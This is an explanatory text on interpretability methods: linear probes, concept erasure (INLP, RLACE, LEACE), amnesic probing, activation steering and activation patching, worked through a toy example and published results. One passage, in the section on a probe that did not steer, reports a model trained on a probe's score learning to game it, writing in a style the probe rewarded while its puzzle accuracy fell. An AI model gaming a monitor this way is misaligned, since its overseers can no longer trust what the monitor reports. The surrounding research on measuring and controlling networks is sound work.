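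A selective probe can still detect the wrong property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may succeed because the activations identify individual words, and most words belong mainly to one category. The paper instead reconstructs the activations from several properties together to compare how much each one contributes.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. But high selectivity is evidence only of what the activations contain, and the network may not use that information.

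### Removing what the probe found

One way to test whether the network uses a property is to remove it from the activations and see whether the output changes. The obvious method is to project out the probe's weight vector w, which means subtracting each activation's component along w. The probe then gives every input the same score.

In Professor X's class, w points along (−1, 2). Projecting it out leaves one number per student, 2 × assignments + grade. Passers average 4 on this number and failers average 0, with a standard deviation of 2.86 within each group. The old classifier is now useless, but much of the information about who passes remains. A new classifier trained on this number gets about 75.8% of students right, compared with 86.8% before the projection.

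Projecting out the difference in means, Δ = (1, 2), leaves 2 × assignments − grade. Students who pass average 2 × 1 − 2 = 0 on this number, and so do students who fail. The two groups also have the same spread, so no classifier can do better than 50%.

The gap between the groups lies along Δ, and w points in a different direction. Removing w therefore leaves part of the gap, the component of Δ perpendicular to w.

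Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced, deals with what is left by repeating the removal:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project its weight vector out of all the activations.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and project out its weights too.
4. Stop when no linear classifier beats guessing the most common label.

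On the student data, the second round of INLP would remove the only remaining direction, hiding who passed by deleting the entire record. Removing Δ instead keeps one number per student. On GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small nonlinear classifier could still distinguish them with 85.0% accuracy after those rounds.

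Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead look directly for the projection that minimizes the accuracy of the best possible classifier. They prove that when the classifier is a linear regression, the direction to remove is the covariance between the features and the label, which with two classes is the direction of Δ. INLP's first step would remove the direction of the regression weights, which point along w.

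Logistic regression has no such exact solution, so their method, RLACE, alternates between two steps. It adjusts the classifier to predict the property better from the projected data, then adjusts the projection to make the classifier's predictions worse. After each change to the projection, it replaces the result with the nearest projection in an allowed set, which limits how many dimensions can be removed. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes INLP as a sequential counterpart of the same adversarial process.

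Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues compared the two methods on short biographies represented by BERT, a language model from 2018. Before any removal, a linear classifier predicted the person's gender correctly 99.3% of the time. Its accuracy was 99.0% after INLP removed one direction and 52.5% after RLACE removed one, which is about the same as always guessing the more common gender. INLP had to remove about 100 directions to lower accuracy that much, and by then the accuracy of predicting the person's profession had dropped from 79.1% to 71.9%, compared with 78.9% after RLACE removed its single direction.

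### A test on GPT-2

An informal experiment on a 48-layer version of GPT-2 suggests that the choice of direction also affects the network's behaviour. The experimenter trained a linear classifier on activations from between layers 23 and 24 to detect whether a sentence was about a man or a woman, then projected out the classifier's direction. A newly trained classifier was still 90% accurate, down from 95%, and the network's outputs barely changed. When the experimenter instead projected out a single direction found by RLACE, accuracy fell to about 50%. The outputs changed much more, and the network sometimes wrote "she" where "he" would have fitted better.

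The corrected explanation of this result is that the classifier found the direction with the clearest separation between the two groups, while RLACE found the one with the largest difference between them. The experimenter initially reported the reverse because the titles on two plots had been swapped.

The student data show the same contrast. Along w, the groups are 1.34 apart and the standard deviation within each is 0.60, so they separate clearly. They are farther apart along Δ, at 2.24, but overlap more because the standard deviation is 1.28. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. By coincidence, the experimenter found the same value in GPT-2.

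INLP and RLACE's first author replied that the team was surprised too. They had started work on RLACE hoping to prove that INLP was optimal, but found that it wasn't optimal for classification. Removing the direction where a property is easiest to detect doesn't necessarily hide the property.

The experiment is better evidence about how to erase a concept than about what GPT-2 uses. The experimenter doubted that even RLACE had isolated a concept of gender. In a smaller model, GPT-Neo-125M, removing the direction RLACE found damaged performance on all topics. An edit may therefore change the output more because it removed more of what the network uses in general.

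### Matching the averages

The experimenter later adopted an explanation from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022). Its method projects out the difference in means once. In the gender experiments from the INLP paper, this single projection had the same effect as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. INLP had seemed better on some secondary tests, such as how well distances between words matched human judgements of similarity. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvements by adding random projections after their own, so the gains appear to be side effects of removing extra dimensions.

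*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant prediction if and only if every class has the same average activation. When the averages match, a linear classifier's average score is the same for every class. If the loss is convex, as in logistic regression, variation around that average cannot reduce the expected loss.

This guarantee concerns the loss, so classification accuracy can still exceed chance. Suppose every member of one group has a value of 0, while in the other group 90% have a value of 1 and 10% have −9, so both groups average 0. If the groups are equally large, a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of cases correctly. In Professor X's class, removing Δ leaves accuracy at exactly 50% because the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread.

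Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE finds the one that changes the activations least on average:

1. Subtract the overall average and rescale the activations so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation.
2. Find the component that correlates with the property.
3. Convert this component back to the original scale and subtract it from the activation.

For a property with two classes, these steps reduce to

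r(x) = x − Δ × wᵀ(x − μ) / wᵀΔ

where μ is the average over both classes. LEACE thus uses w to work out how far to move each case and Δ for the direction. In Professor X's class, wᵀ(x − μ) is the student's log-odds and wᵀΔ is 5. The average passer has log-odds of 2.5, so LEACE subtracts half of Δ and moves that student from (1, 2) to (0.5, 1). The average failer moves from (0, 0) to the same point. A student who is already on the decision boundary stays put.

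Every student ends up on the old boundary, and the best classifier is again 50% accurate. Students move an average squared distance of 2.25, compared with 2.89 for an ordinary projection along Δ that keeps the overall average fixed. Projecting out w in the same way reduces the average squared distance to 0.81, but a classifier can still reach 75.8% accuracy.

Equal averages over the whole data set can also hide differences within parts of it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues noted that gender might be undetectable across all biographies but still detectable within those of nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore contrasts LEACE's condition, which applies to the data set as a whole, with one that must hold within each category of the task.

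### What changes when a property is gone

In amnesic probing, researchers erase a property from a network's activations and measure how much worse its predictions become. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) applied this to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*, using INLP for the erasure. They compared the damage with that from removing random directions, since almost any edit makes a network somewhat worse. How accurately a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much the network's predictions depended on it.

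Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that amnesic probing can also indicate that a network uses a property when it doesn't. They prove that a probe may use correlated features even when these add no accuracy, because the property's own features already give 100%. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest case.

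Suppose an activation has one number for gender and one for profession, and the data consist of two women, at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two men, at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The gender number alone perfectly separates the women from the men, with a margin of 1. Giving both numbers equal weight increases the margin to 1.41, so a probe that maximizes the margin uses profession as well.

Projecting out this probe's direction replaces each person's profession number with half of (profession − gender), so a classifier that ignored gender before the edit now depends on it. For example, two people with a profession number of 1 and gender numbers of −3 and 3 end up with profession numbers of 2 and −1, on opposite sides of zero.

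Kumar and colleagues then tested INLP on classifiers they had trained not to use a given property. In one task, the classifier had to detect whether a sentence contained a number word, and INLP removed information about the sentence's length. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance, and it fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated. In another task, which was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, removing information about negation words also reduced accuracy to chance whenever the two labels were correlated. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers used length and negation.

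Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In one setting, when accuracy on number words began to fall, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before the removal.

INLP's first author accepts that the method relies on correlation and that such failures can be constructed, but considers the method effective in practice. LEACE avoids some of the damage because it doesn't choose its direction by maximising a margin. In the example with four people, Δ is (4, 0), so removing it leaves profession untouched. But if the women also had higher profession numbers on average, Δ would also have a profession component. Any method that prevents linear classifiers from recovering gender would then have to alter the profession number, because that number would itself predict gender.

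Kumar and colleagues suggest training the probe only on cases with the same main-task label, so that it can't use the label as a proxy for the property. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE that hides the property while keeping the covariance between the activations and the task label.

The *LEACE* paper repeated the amnesic probing experiment on BERT for parts of speech and showed that the erasure method matters. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still detect parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. With INLP, the damage to BERT's predictions was greatest at layer 6, while with LEACE it was small until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. A researcher using INLP would therefore conclude that BERT uses grammar in the middle of the network, while one using LEACE would conclude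 that it does so near the end. Linear probes for parts of speech do best at earlier layers.

Because LEACE changes so little, the same paper could apply it at every layer in turn. In the language model LLaMA 7B, erasing part-of-speech information from all layers raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left the error at 0.69. An older erasure method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features raised the error to 3.24, so a study using only that method would have greatly overstated how much the model relies on grammar.

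LEACE may overstate it too. In three of the four Pythia models in the experiment, the error after erasure was higher than that of a rule that guesses words from their overall frequency alone. A model that had lost only its information about grammar should do better. Editing every layer may also produce activations unlike any the later layers received in training. The comparison with random directions doesn't rule this out, since it matches the number of dimensions removed but probably not the size of the change.

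More recently, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits the direction of a probe that detects whether a statement is true into smaller parts before testing it. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe's weights seldom changed the model's behaviour. Removing features chosen for both their alignment and how they were active in the data flipped the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often.

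## Which direction to push when steering a network

Steering adds a vector to a network's activations in order to change its output, for example to make a language model treat a false statement as true. In its simplest form, it replaces an activation x with

x + αv

where v is the direction and α sets how far to push. Someone who has trained an accurate probe already has one candidate for v, the probe's weight vector w. The difference in means, Δ, is another, and the gradient of the network's own output is a third. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, borrow the term "predict/control discrepancy" for a common finding, which is that the features that best predict a network's behaviour are often not the ones that best control it.

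### What each direction assumes

Adding w raises the probe's score more than adding any other vector of the same length. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel et al., 2023) describes this as one gradient step on the score. This step will change the network's output in the intended way if the network reads the property roughly as the probe does. But the probe learned to separate two classes and the network learned to predict text, so they may read the same activation differently.

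Adding Δ moves the average of one class onto the average of the other. This requires no assumption about how later layers use the activation, but Δ includes every average difference between the classes, so Δ for gender may also have a component related to nursing.

A researcher can compute a steering direction from the network's gradient without labelled classes. The researcher picks an output, such as how much more probability the model assigns to "TRUE" than to "FALSE", and calculates how it responds to a tiny change in each number of the activation. This gives the direction that increases the output fastest at that point, but it may have little to do with the property of interest. Because networks are nonlinear, the direction also differs between inputs and is only reliable for small steps.

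Both w and the gradient depend on the units. If Professor X recorded grades in tenths of a standard deviation, the classifier would make the same predictions, but the weight on grade would fall from 3.33 to 0.33 while the weight on assignments stayed at −1.67. Measured in standard deviations, a step along the new w would lower assignments 50 times as much as it raised the grade. Adding Δ leads to the same point in any units, because Δ is the difference between two points.

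### Three directions and three ways of reading

Suppose a layer represents each statement by two numbers with the same distribution as the students' scores. False statements average (0, 0), as failing students did, and true statements average (1, 2), so the probe has the same weights as Professor X's classifier, w = (−1.67, 3.33). Suppose also that the correlation of 0.8 within each group comes from how formal a statement is, which is unrelated to its truth and raises both numbers equally.

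A later layer multiplies the two numbers by weights r and adds the results. The gradient of this output with respect to the two numbers is r, so adding a vector v to them changes the output by r · v.

| Vector added | Output change if r = (1, 0) | Output change if r = (2, −1) | Output change if r = w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w | −1.67 | −6.67 | +13.89 |
| Δ | +1.00 | 0 | +5.00 |
| r | +1.00 | +5.00 | +13.89 |

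With r = (1, 0), the later layer reads only the first number, which is higher on average for true statements. Adding Δ raises the output, as intended, but adding w lowers it because the probe gives the first number a negative weight to cancel formality.

With r = (2, −1), true and false statements both have an average output of 0. The output also varies equally within the two groups, so it carries no information about truth, and adding Δ does nothing. Yet adding w moves the output by −6.67, about five times its standard deviation. The reason is that w mixes two changes:

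w = 5 × (1, 2) − 6.67 × (1, 1)

The first part of w makes the statement "truer" and the second makes it less formal. Only the second part affects the later layer. A researcher who saw the output change after adding w might conclude that the network uses truth, when in this example it uses only formality.

If r = w, the network reads truth exactly as the probe does. A step along w then moves the output farther than a step of the same length in any other direction, and 1.67 times as far as one along Δ. Probe directions should therefore steer well in networks whose later layers cancel the same noise as the probe.

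### How far is too far?

Later layers learned to process the activations that occur in ordinary use, and their response to very different ones is hard to predict. Adding Δ moves the average false statement exactly onto the average true one. Adding all of w moves it to (−1.67, 3.33), and only about one true statement in 600 million is that far from the average true statement, measured by a distance that accounts for the correlation.

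The length of the step matters as much as its direction. Adding w scaled down to (−0.6, 1.2) still gives the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. About a fifth of true statements are at least as far from the true average as the edited point, so it is well within the usual range. Adding 3Δ to the average false statement overshoots the true average by so much that only about one true statement in 22,000 is as far from it.

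Moving along the gradient can quickly take the numbers outside their usual range because the gradient doesn't follow how they vary together. Adding r = (2, −1) raises one number and lowers the other, although the two normally rise and fall together. Only about one false statement in 90,000 is as far from the false average as the point reached by adding r to that average.

### Moving one class onto the other

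The CS 221M slides call the difference in means "an example of activation transport". They don't define the term, but in mathematics, transport means moving one distribution so that it matches another. In the example, adding (1, 2) to every false statement gives them the same averages as the true statements. Since the two groups also have the same spread and correlation, the whole distributions then match. No other way of matching them has a smaller average squared distance moved.

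If the groups differ in spread, adding Δ matches only their averages. Suppose the second number had a standard deviation of 1 among false statements and 0.5 among true ones. To match the spread as well, we would also have to halve each false statement's distance from the average, so a false statement at 1 would move to 2.5 instead of 3. Li and colleagues relate the shift between means to whitening and colouring, which removes one group's spread and correlations and then adds the other's.

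Transport can work on a network because the later layers receive only the activations. If the steered false statements had the same distribution of activations as the true ones at every token, the network would produce the same distribution of outputs for both. This holds for any r, even if the later layers are nonlinear, so the researcher doesn't need to know which numbers those layers use. In practice, researchers usually match only the averages, often at a few tokens, so the result is less certain.

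A student's exam result, by contrast, can depend on things the two scores don't record, such as preparation before the course. If that preparation decides who passes, and Professor X adds 1 to every failing student's assignments score and 2 to their grade, the failing students' records will have the same distribution as the passing students' records, but all the failing students will still fail.

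Even in a network, successful transport doesn't show that the labelled property changed the output. If the average difference Δ for gender also contains nursing, the output may change because of the nursing part. The researcher has learned that something in Δ affects the output, which helps more with controlling the network than with explaining it.

### Making false statements seem true

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives a geometric argument like the formality example. If a second feature's direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from truth, which reduces interference from that feature. The difference in means still finds the truth direction as long as the second feature is unrelated to truth in the data.

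Marks and Tegmark tested this on LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained the probes on simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. For the test, they used statements about the meanings of Spanish words, each placed after two examples labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added a direction to a few activations near the end of the statement and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

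The first number in each cell of the table is for making false statements seem true, and the second is for making true statements seem false. A score of 0 means that steering had no effect. A score of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse.

| Statements used to find the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means |
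| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

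In the 13B model, the difference in means steered far better in every row, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally accurately. Part of this gap may come from the length of the steps. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that its own probe would score the average false statement like the average true one. This makes the step along w shorter than Δ whenever the two point in different directions. In the two-number example, the step along w would be 1.34 long and Δ would be 2.24 long.

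In the 70B model, however, directions from logistic regression were almost perfect at making true statements seem false, scoring from 0.96 to 1.02 on the four sets of true and false statements. They did better than the difference in means on the two sets about cities. Perhaps the larger model reads truth more like the probe does, as in the example with r = w. It may also be easier to make a model reject a true statement than accept a false one, since almost any disturbance could make a true statement look wrong. A comparison with random directions would help distinguish these explanations.

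The last row of the table shows a weakness of Δ. The training data for that row were texts that ended in either a very likely word or an unlikely one, rather than factual statements. In the 13B model, the difference between the two groups' averages still moved false statements 70% of the way to true. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements. A researcher who had labelled this direction "truth" would have misidentified what it changed, despite the impressive steering result.

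### Which direction reads best on new data

No linear classifier beats w on data like its training data, but w's advantage depends on the correlations staying the same. In Professor X's class, w gets 86.8% of students right, and a classifier that uses Δ as its weights gets 80.9%. If the two scores stopped being correlated within each group, w would fall to 74.9%, because its negative weight on assignments would subtract noise that no longer appeared in the grade. Δ would rise to 86.8%.

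Marks and Tegmark therefore use w = Σ⁻¹Δ to classify new statements of the same kind as the training data, and Δ alone to classify other kinds of statements.

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, tested how well probes work on harder problems than those they were trained on. They fine-tuned 24 language models to judge additions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice". When the name was "Bob", the models learned to answer as if the first digit of every sum should be one higher. The researchers trained the probes on Alice's easy problems, then tested whether they could identify correct sums among Bob's hard ones, where the models' own answers were wrong.

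The difference in means scored 0.81, logistic regression 0.74 and linear discriminant analysis 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The result comes from one artificial task, but it suggests that correcting for correlations can hurt when the new data differ from the old.

### Steering towards truthful answers

Li and colleagues compared directions on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each of LLaMA-7B's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and steered only the heads with the most accurate probes. Unlike Marks and Tegmark, they tuned the steering strength separately for each direction. The score multiplies how truthful the answers are by how informative they are, so a model can't do well by refusing to comment.

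| Direction | Truthful and informative (%) | Prediction loss on ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 30.5 | 2.16 |
| Random | 31.2 | 2.19 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 | 2.21 |
| Difference in means | 42.3 | 2.41 |

Steering along the probe's direction worked better than steering along a random one, and the difference in means worked better still. But it also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Li and colleagues found that the model could be pushed harder along the difference in means, which may explain some of its advantage.

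Steering worked best at a strength of 20 standard deviations of the activations along the direction. The probe on the most accurate head was right 83.3% of the time. If the two groups are bell-shaped with equal spread, that accuracy puts their averages about two standard deviations apart. Steering therefore pushed each head at least about ten times as far as needed to move one average onto the other. Transport may explain why Δ is a good direction, but it can't explain why such a large step worked.

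Probe accuracy was still useful for choosing where to steer. When Li and colleagues steered every head instead of the ones with the best probes, the score was only 35.4%.

### Detection and steering across 500 concepts

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared many more methods on two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they generated 144 training texts, half of which expressed the concept. They then tested how well each method detected the concept in new texts and steered the model towards it while the model followed unrelated instructions.

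Another language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a low rating on any one lowers it sharply. Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each method and concept on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

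| Method | Detection (chance 0.5, perfect 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained on the model's output | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Vector trained on detection and output (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
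| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference in means and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high at steering. In the two rows for sparse autoencoders, choosing the feature that best detected the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

Training a vector on the model's output uses the gradient of that output at every step. A vector trained only to make texts about the concept more likely did worst, while ReFT-r1, which was also trained to detect the concept, did better than any other steering vector. The first vector may have done poorly because it was trained at one length and then rescaled for the test.

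All the steering vectors did much worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. The difference in means did better than the probe but still scored only 0.239 out of 2.

Bhalla and colleagues tested a direction closer to the network's gradient. The logit lens interprets activations using the weights the network uses to score each possible next token. At the last step before scoring, a token's weights are the gradient of its score. Bhalla and colleagues adapted this method for steering and corrected for the overlap between different tokens' weights.

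On simple topics, steering with logit lens worked better than probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders across four language models. The paper suggests this is probably because probes and steering vectors learned spurious correlations, and because the descriptions of autoencoder features are often wrong. However, logit lens has an advantage when a topic matches a particular word, because raising that word's score directly makes the model more likely to write it. Steering also often made the text less coherent, and prompting again did better.

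### Concepts in image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers call a concept's direction a concept activation vector, and usually take it from a linear classifier's weights. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) propose using the activation pattern instead. For a concept that is either present or absent, this gives the same direction as the difference in means.

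They could check the direction because they had added some of the concepts themselves. For example, they put timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, and the resulting change in activation gave the true direction. At every layer they tested, the pattern was closer to that direction than the classifier's weights were, although the weights were better at separating photographs with timestamps from those without.

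Pahde and colleagues also used the output's gradient, but to measure sensitivity rather than to steer. They took its dot product with the concept vector, the same calculation as r · v in the two-number example. In one test, they built a model with weights (1, −1) and a concept that lay along (1, 1), so the concept had no effect on the output. The pattern gave a sensitivity of zero, while the classifier's weights gave a positive or negative value depending on the direction of unrelated noise, as w did with r = (2, −1).

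They then retrained networks to ignore unwanted concepts by penalising sensitivity along each vector. In a network called VGG-16, they estimated that the timestamp's share of the decision fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern, but only to 54% with the best of four classifiers.

The pattern was not always better. With another network, ResNet-18, it raised accuracy on photographs with timestamps from 54% to 73%, but accuracy on clean photographs fell from 84% to 76%. The same network also learned to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their hands, with extra brightness as the unwanted concept. On brightened X-rays, the direction from logistic regression gave 74% accuracy and the pattern gave 67%. Pahde and colleagues suspect that useful signals correlated with the brightness direction. The difference in means would include those signals, so penalising it would make the network rely on them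 less.

### An accurate probe that did not steer

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student report, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) give an example of a probe that is very good at reading. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a puzzle that involves combining three or four numbers to reach a target. At the end of the model's written reasoning, a probe predicted whether the model's answer would be correct, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 attempts at each puzzle raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

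They then added the probe's direction to the activation at the end of the reasoning and let the model continue. Without steering, the model solved 57.7% of 97 puzzles.

| Strength of the push | Probe direction (% solved) | Random direction (% solved) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 56.7 | 63.9 |
| 1 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| 2 | 51.5 | 54.6 |

The probe's direction did no better overall than a random one. With 97 puzzles, the difference between two results has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. The experiment also changed the activation at only one token, and the model could still attend to its unedited reasoning.

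A simpler explanation may be that the probe found a sign of good reasoning, which results from the reasoning and does not cause it. Adding that sign afterwards does not correct the arithmetic, though the probe's direction might still have changed something else, such as how confident the model sounded. Similarly, Professor X could raise a student's grade by marking more leniently, but this would not improve the student's work.

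Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried rewarding the model during training for a high probe score. The model learned to write in a style that the probe associated with correct answers, and its accuracy on the puzzles was about 25 percentage points lower. When they repeated the steering test on this model, steering along the probe's direction at strength 1 gave accuracy eight points higher than steering along a random direction. They interpret this as evidence that training had made the probe's direction partly causal. The difference could easily be due to chance in a sample as small as the first one, but their interpretation is plausible, since the training had rewarded the model for changing its activations along that direction.

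## How causal probing tests what a network uses

Causal probing changes a network's activations, as steering does, but to find out what the network uses rather than to get a different output. A researcher alters how the network represents a property and observes whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Suppose a language model has to fill the gap in "The boy with the keys ___ the door". If it uses the subject's grammatical number to choose the verb, changing its representation of "boy" from singular to plural should make it prefer "lock" to "locks".

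A nullifying intervention erases the property, so that the activation no longer indicates whether the subject is singular or plural. INLP, RLACE and LEACE are designed to do this. A counterfactual intervention changes the property to another value, for example from singular to plural, so that the activation represents a plural subject. In Professor X's class, moving every student onto the decision boundary is a nullifying intervention, while adding Δ to a failing student's scores is a counterfactual one.

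If a network uses the subject's number to choose a verb form, a nullifying intervention, which erases the number information, should make the singular and plural forms about equally probable. A counterfactual intervention, which reverses the number, should make the network favor the other form. This switch is usually stronger evidence, because many kinds of damage can make the two forms about equally probable, but few would give the other form a high probability.

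### Swapping "his" for "her"

Activation patching takes the new value from a second run of the network, so it doesn't need a probe. Fabien Roger, in a post written at SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, uses two sentences that differ in one word:

A: "but her favorite color is"

B: "but his favorite color is"

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on A and store its activations at a chosen layer.
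2. Run the network on B up to the same layer.
3. Replace some part of B's activations with the same part of A's.
4. Run the remaining layers and record the probability of a word such as "pink".

If the researcher replaces everything at that layer, the remaining layers receive exactly what they would receive for A and give exactly the same output. Patching is informative when the replaced part is smaller, such as one attention head, one token or one direction. To patch along a direction d of length 1, the researcher changes only the component of the activation along d:

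patched activation = x_B + (d · x_A − d · x_B) d

Roger measures the result with a success rate:

success rate = (P(pink) after patching − P(pink) for B) / (P(pink) for A − P(pink) for B)

Suppose the network gives "pink" a probability of 10% after "her favorite color is" and 2% after "his favorite color is". If patching raises the second probability to 8%, it closes 6 of the 8 percentage points between the two, so the success rate is 6/8, or 0.75.

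Because the two sentences differ only in the pronoun, the difference between the runs can't come from a correlated topic such as nursing, which can confound a gender probe. But patching works best for properties that allow such closely matched pairs. If the sentences also differ in other ways, a low success rate may reflect those differences.

A high success rate doesn't show that the direction encodes only gender, since copying the whole layer would succeed every time. So Roger also measured how much each gender direction affected sentences about politics and general facts. He tested the directions on sentences unlike the ones used to find them, because a direction can work on familiar sentences for the wrong reason.

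A patch that doesn't change the output is also hard to interpret. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that counterfactual methods can miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect. Suppose two attention heads both carry the information that sentence A is about a woman, and either is enough to make "pink" likely. Replacing one head's output with its value from B changes nothing, because the other head still carries the information. A researcher who patched the heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network used neither.

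### Learning a direction from the intervention

Roger first used patching to compare existing methods on the language model GPT-J. The training sentences began with phrases like "She took" and "He took", which the network should continue with "her" and "his". The probe's direction did almost as badly as the difference between the network's output weights for "she" and "he". Only the direction from RLACE also worked on harder sentences, such as "Arden loves to dance, but". It worked to some extent in French too, although all the training sentences were in English.

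He then used patching to find the direction itself. His method, Causal Direction Extraction (CDE), starts with pairs of sentences that differ only in the target property. For each pair, it compares the network's next-token probabilities after the patch with its probabilities for sentence A. It measures the difference with a symmetrised KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Gradient descent then adjusts d to reduce this divergence, while the network's weights stay fixed.

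CDE did slightly better than RLACE at patching gender, which is unsurprising because CDE trains for success at patching. It took about 15 minutes, compared with a few hours for RLACE. CDE also did well when Roger erased the direction instead of patching it. Results were poor for American political parties and moderate for a direction that distinguished prompts full of true statements from prompts full of false ones.

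Roger later added that he was less excited about the technique. CDE worked much less well on ordinary web text in which he automatically swapped names and pronouns, while methods based on the difference in means still worked reasonably well. Erasing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks. Roger had written only five sentence patterns for training, so CDE may have found a direction that suited short, simple sentences rather than one that GPT-J uses for gender in general.

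Distributed alignment search (DAS) applies a similar idea to a wider range of problems. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task, such as "the subject's number determines the verb's number", and looks for the part of the activation that plays the role of the subject's number. That part can be a direction spanning many of the activation's values, which is why the method is called distributed. DAS usually trains the direction to make the other sentence's correct word as likely as possible. CDE reaches its optimum once the patched output matches the output for sentence A, but this DAS objective keeps rewarding a higher probability, even above what the network would give for a real plural subject.

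*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared DAS with six other ways of choosing a direction, using 29 grammatical tasks and nine language models from the Pythia family, with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The researchers patched a single direction and measured how far the log-odds moved, here from "is" towards "are". If "is" was nine times as likely as "are" before the patch and one-ninth as likely afterwards, the change is ln 81, or about 4.4.

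In a control task, the patch had to produce "dog" for one kind of subject and "give" for the other. Nothing in English connects these words with singular and plural subjects, so a method that succeeds on this task is forcing the output. The table shows the results for the largest model, averaged over tasks and layers.

| Direction | Effect on log-odds | Effect minus control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
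| Probe weights | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means clustering | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had nearly three times the effect of the probe, but the probe scored higher after the control was subtracted. (The difference can exceed the effect because a patch can move the arbitrary words the wrong way.) The same was true of every model with at least 160 million parameters. DAS also found effects in an untrained network with random weights. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from access to the network's output during training.

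The probe did better than the difference in means here, unlike in most of the steering experiments. Linear discriminant analysis did barely better than chance, although its formula, Σ⁻¹Δ, gives the best possible classifier for Professor X's class. Each task had only 400 training examples, probably far too few to estimate Σ for activations with thousands of dimensions. So the ranking depends partly on how much data each method needs.

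### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

An intervention may leave the output unchanged because the network doesn't use the property, or because the intervention didn't change it properly. If the output does change, the cause may be something other than the property that the intervention also altered. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) checks the intervention before drawing conclusions about the network.

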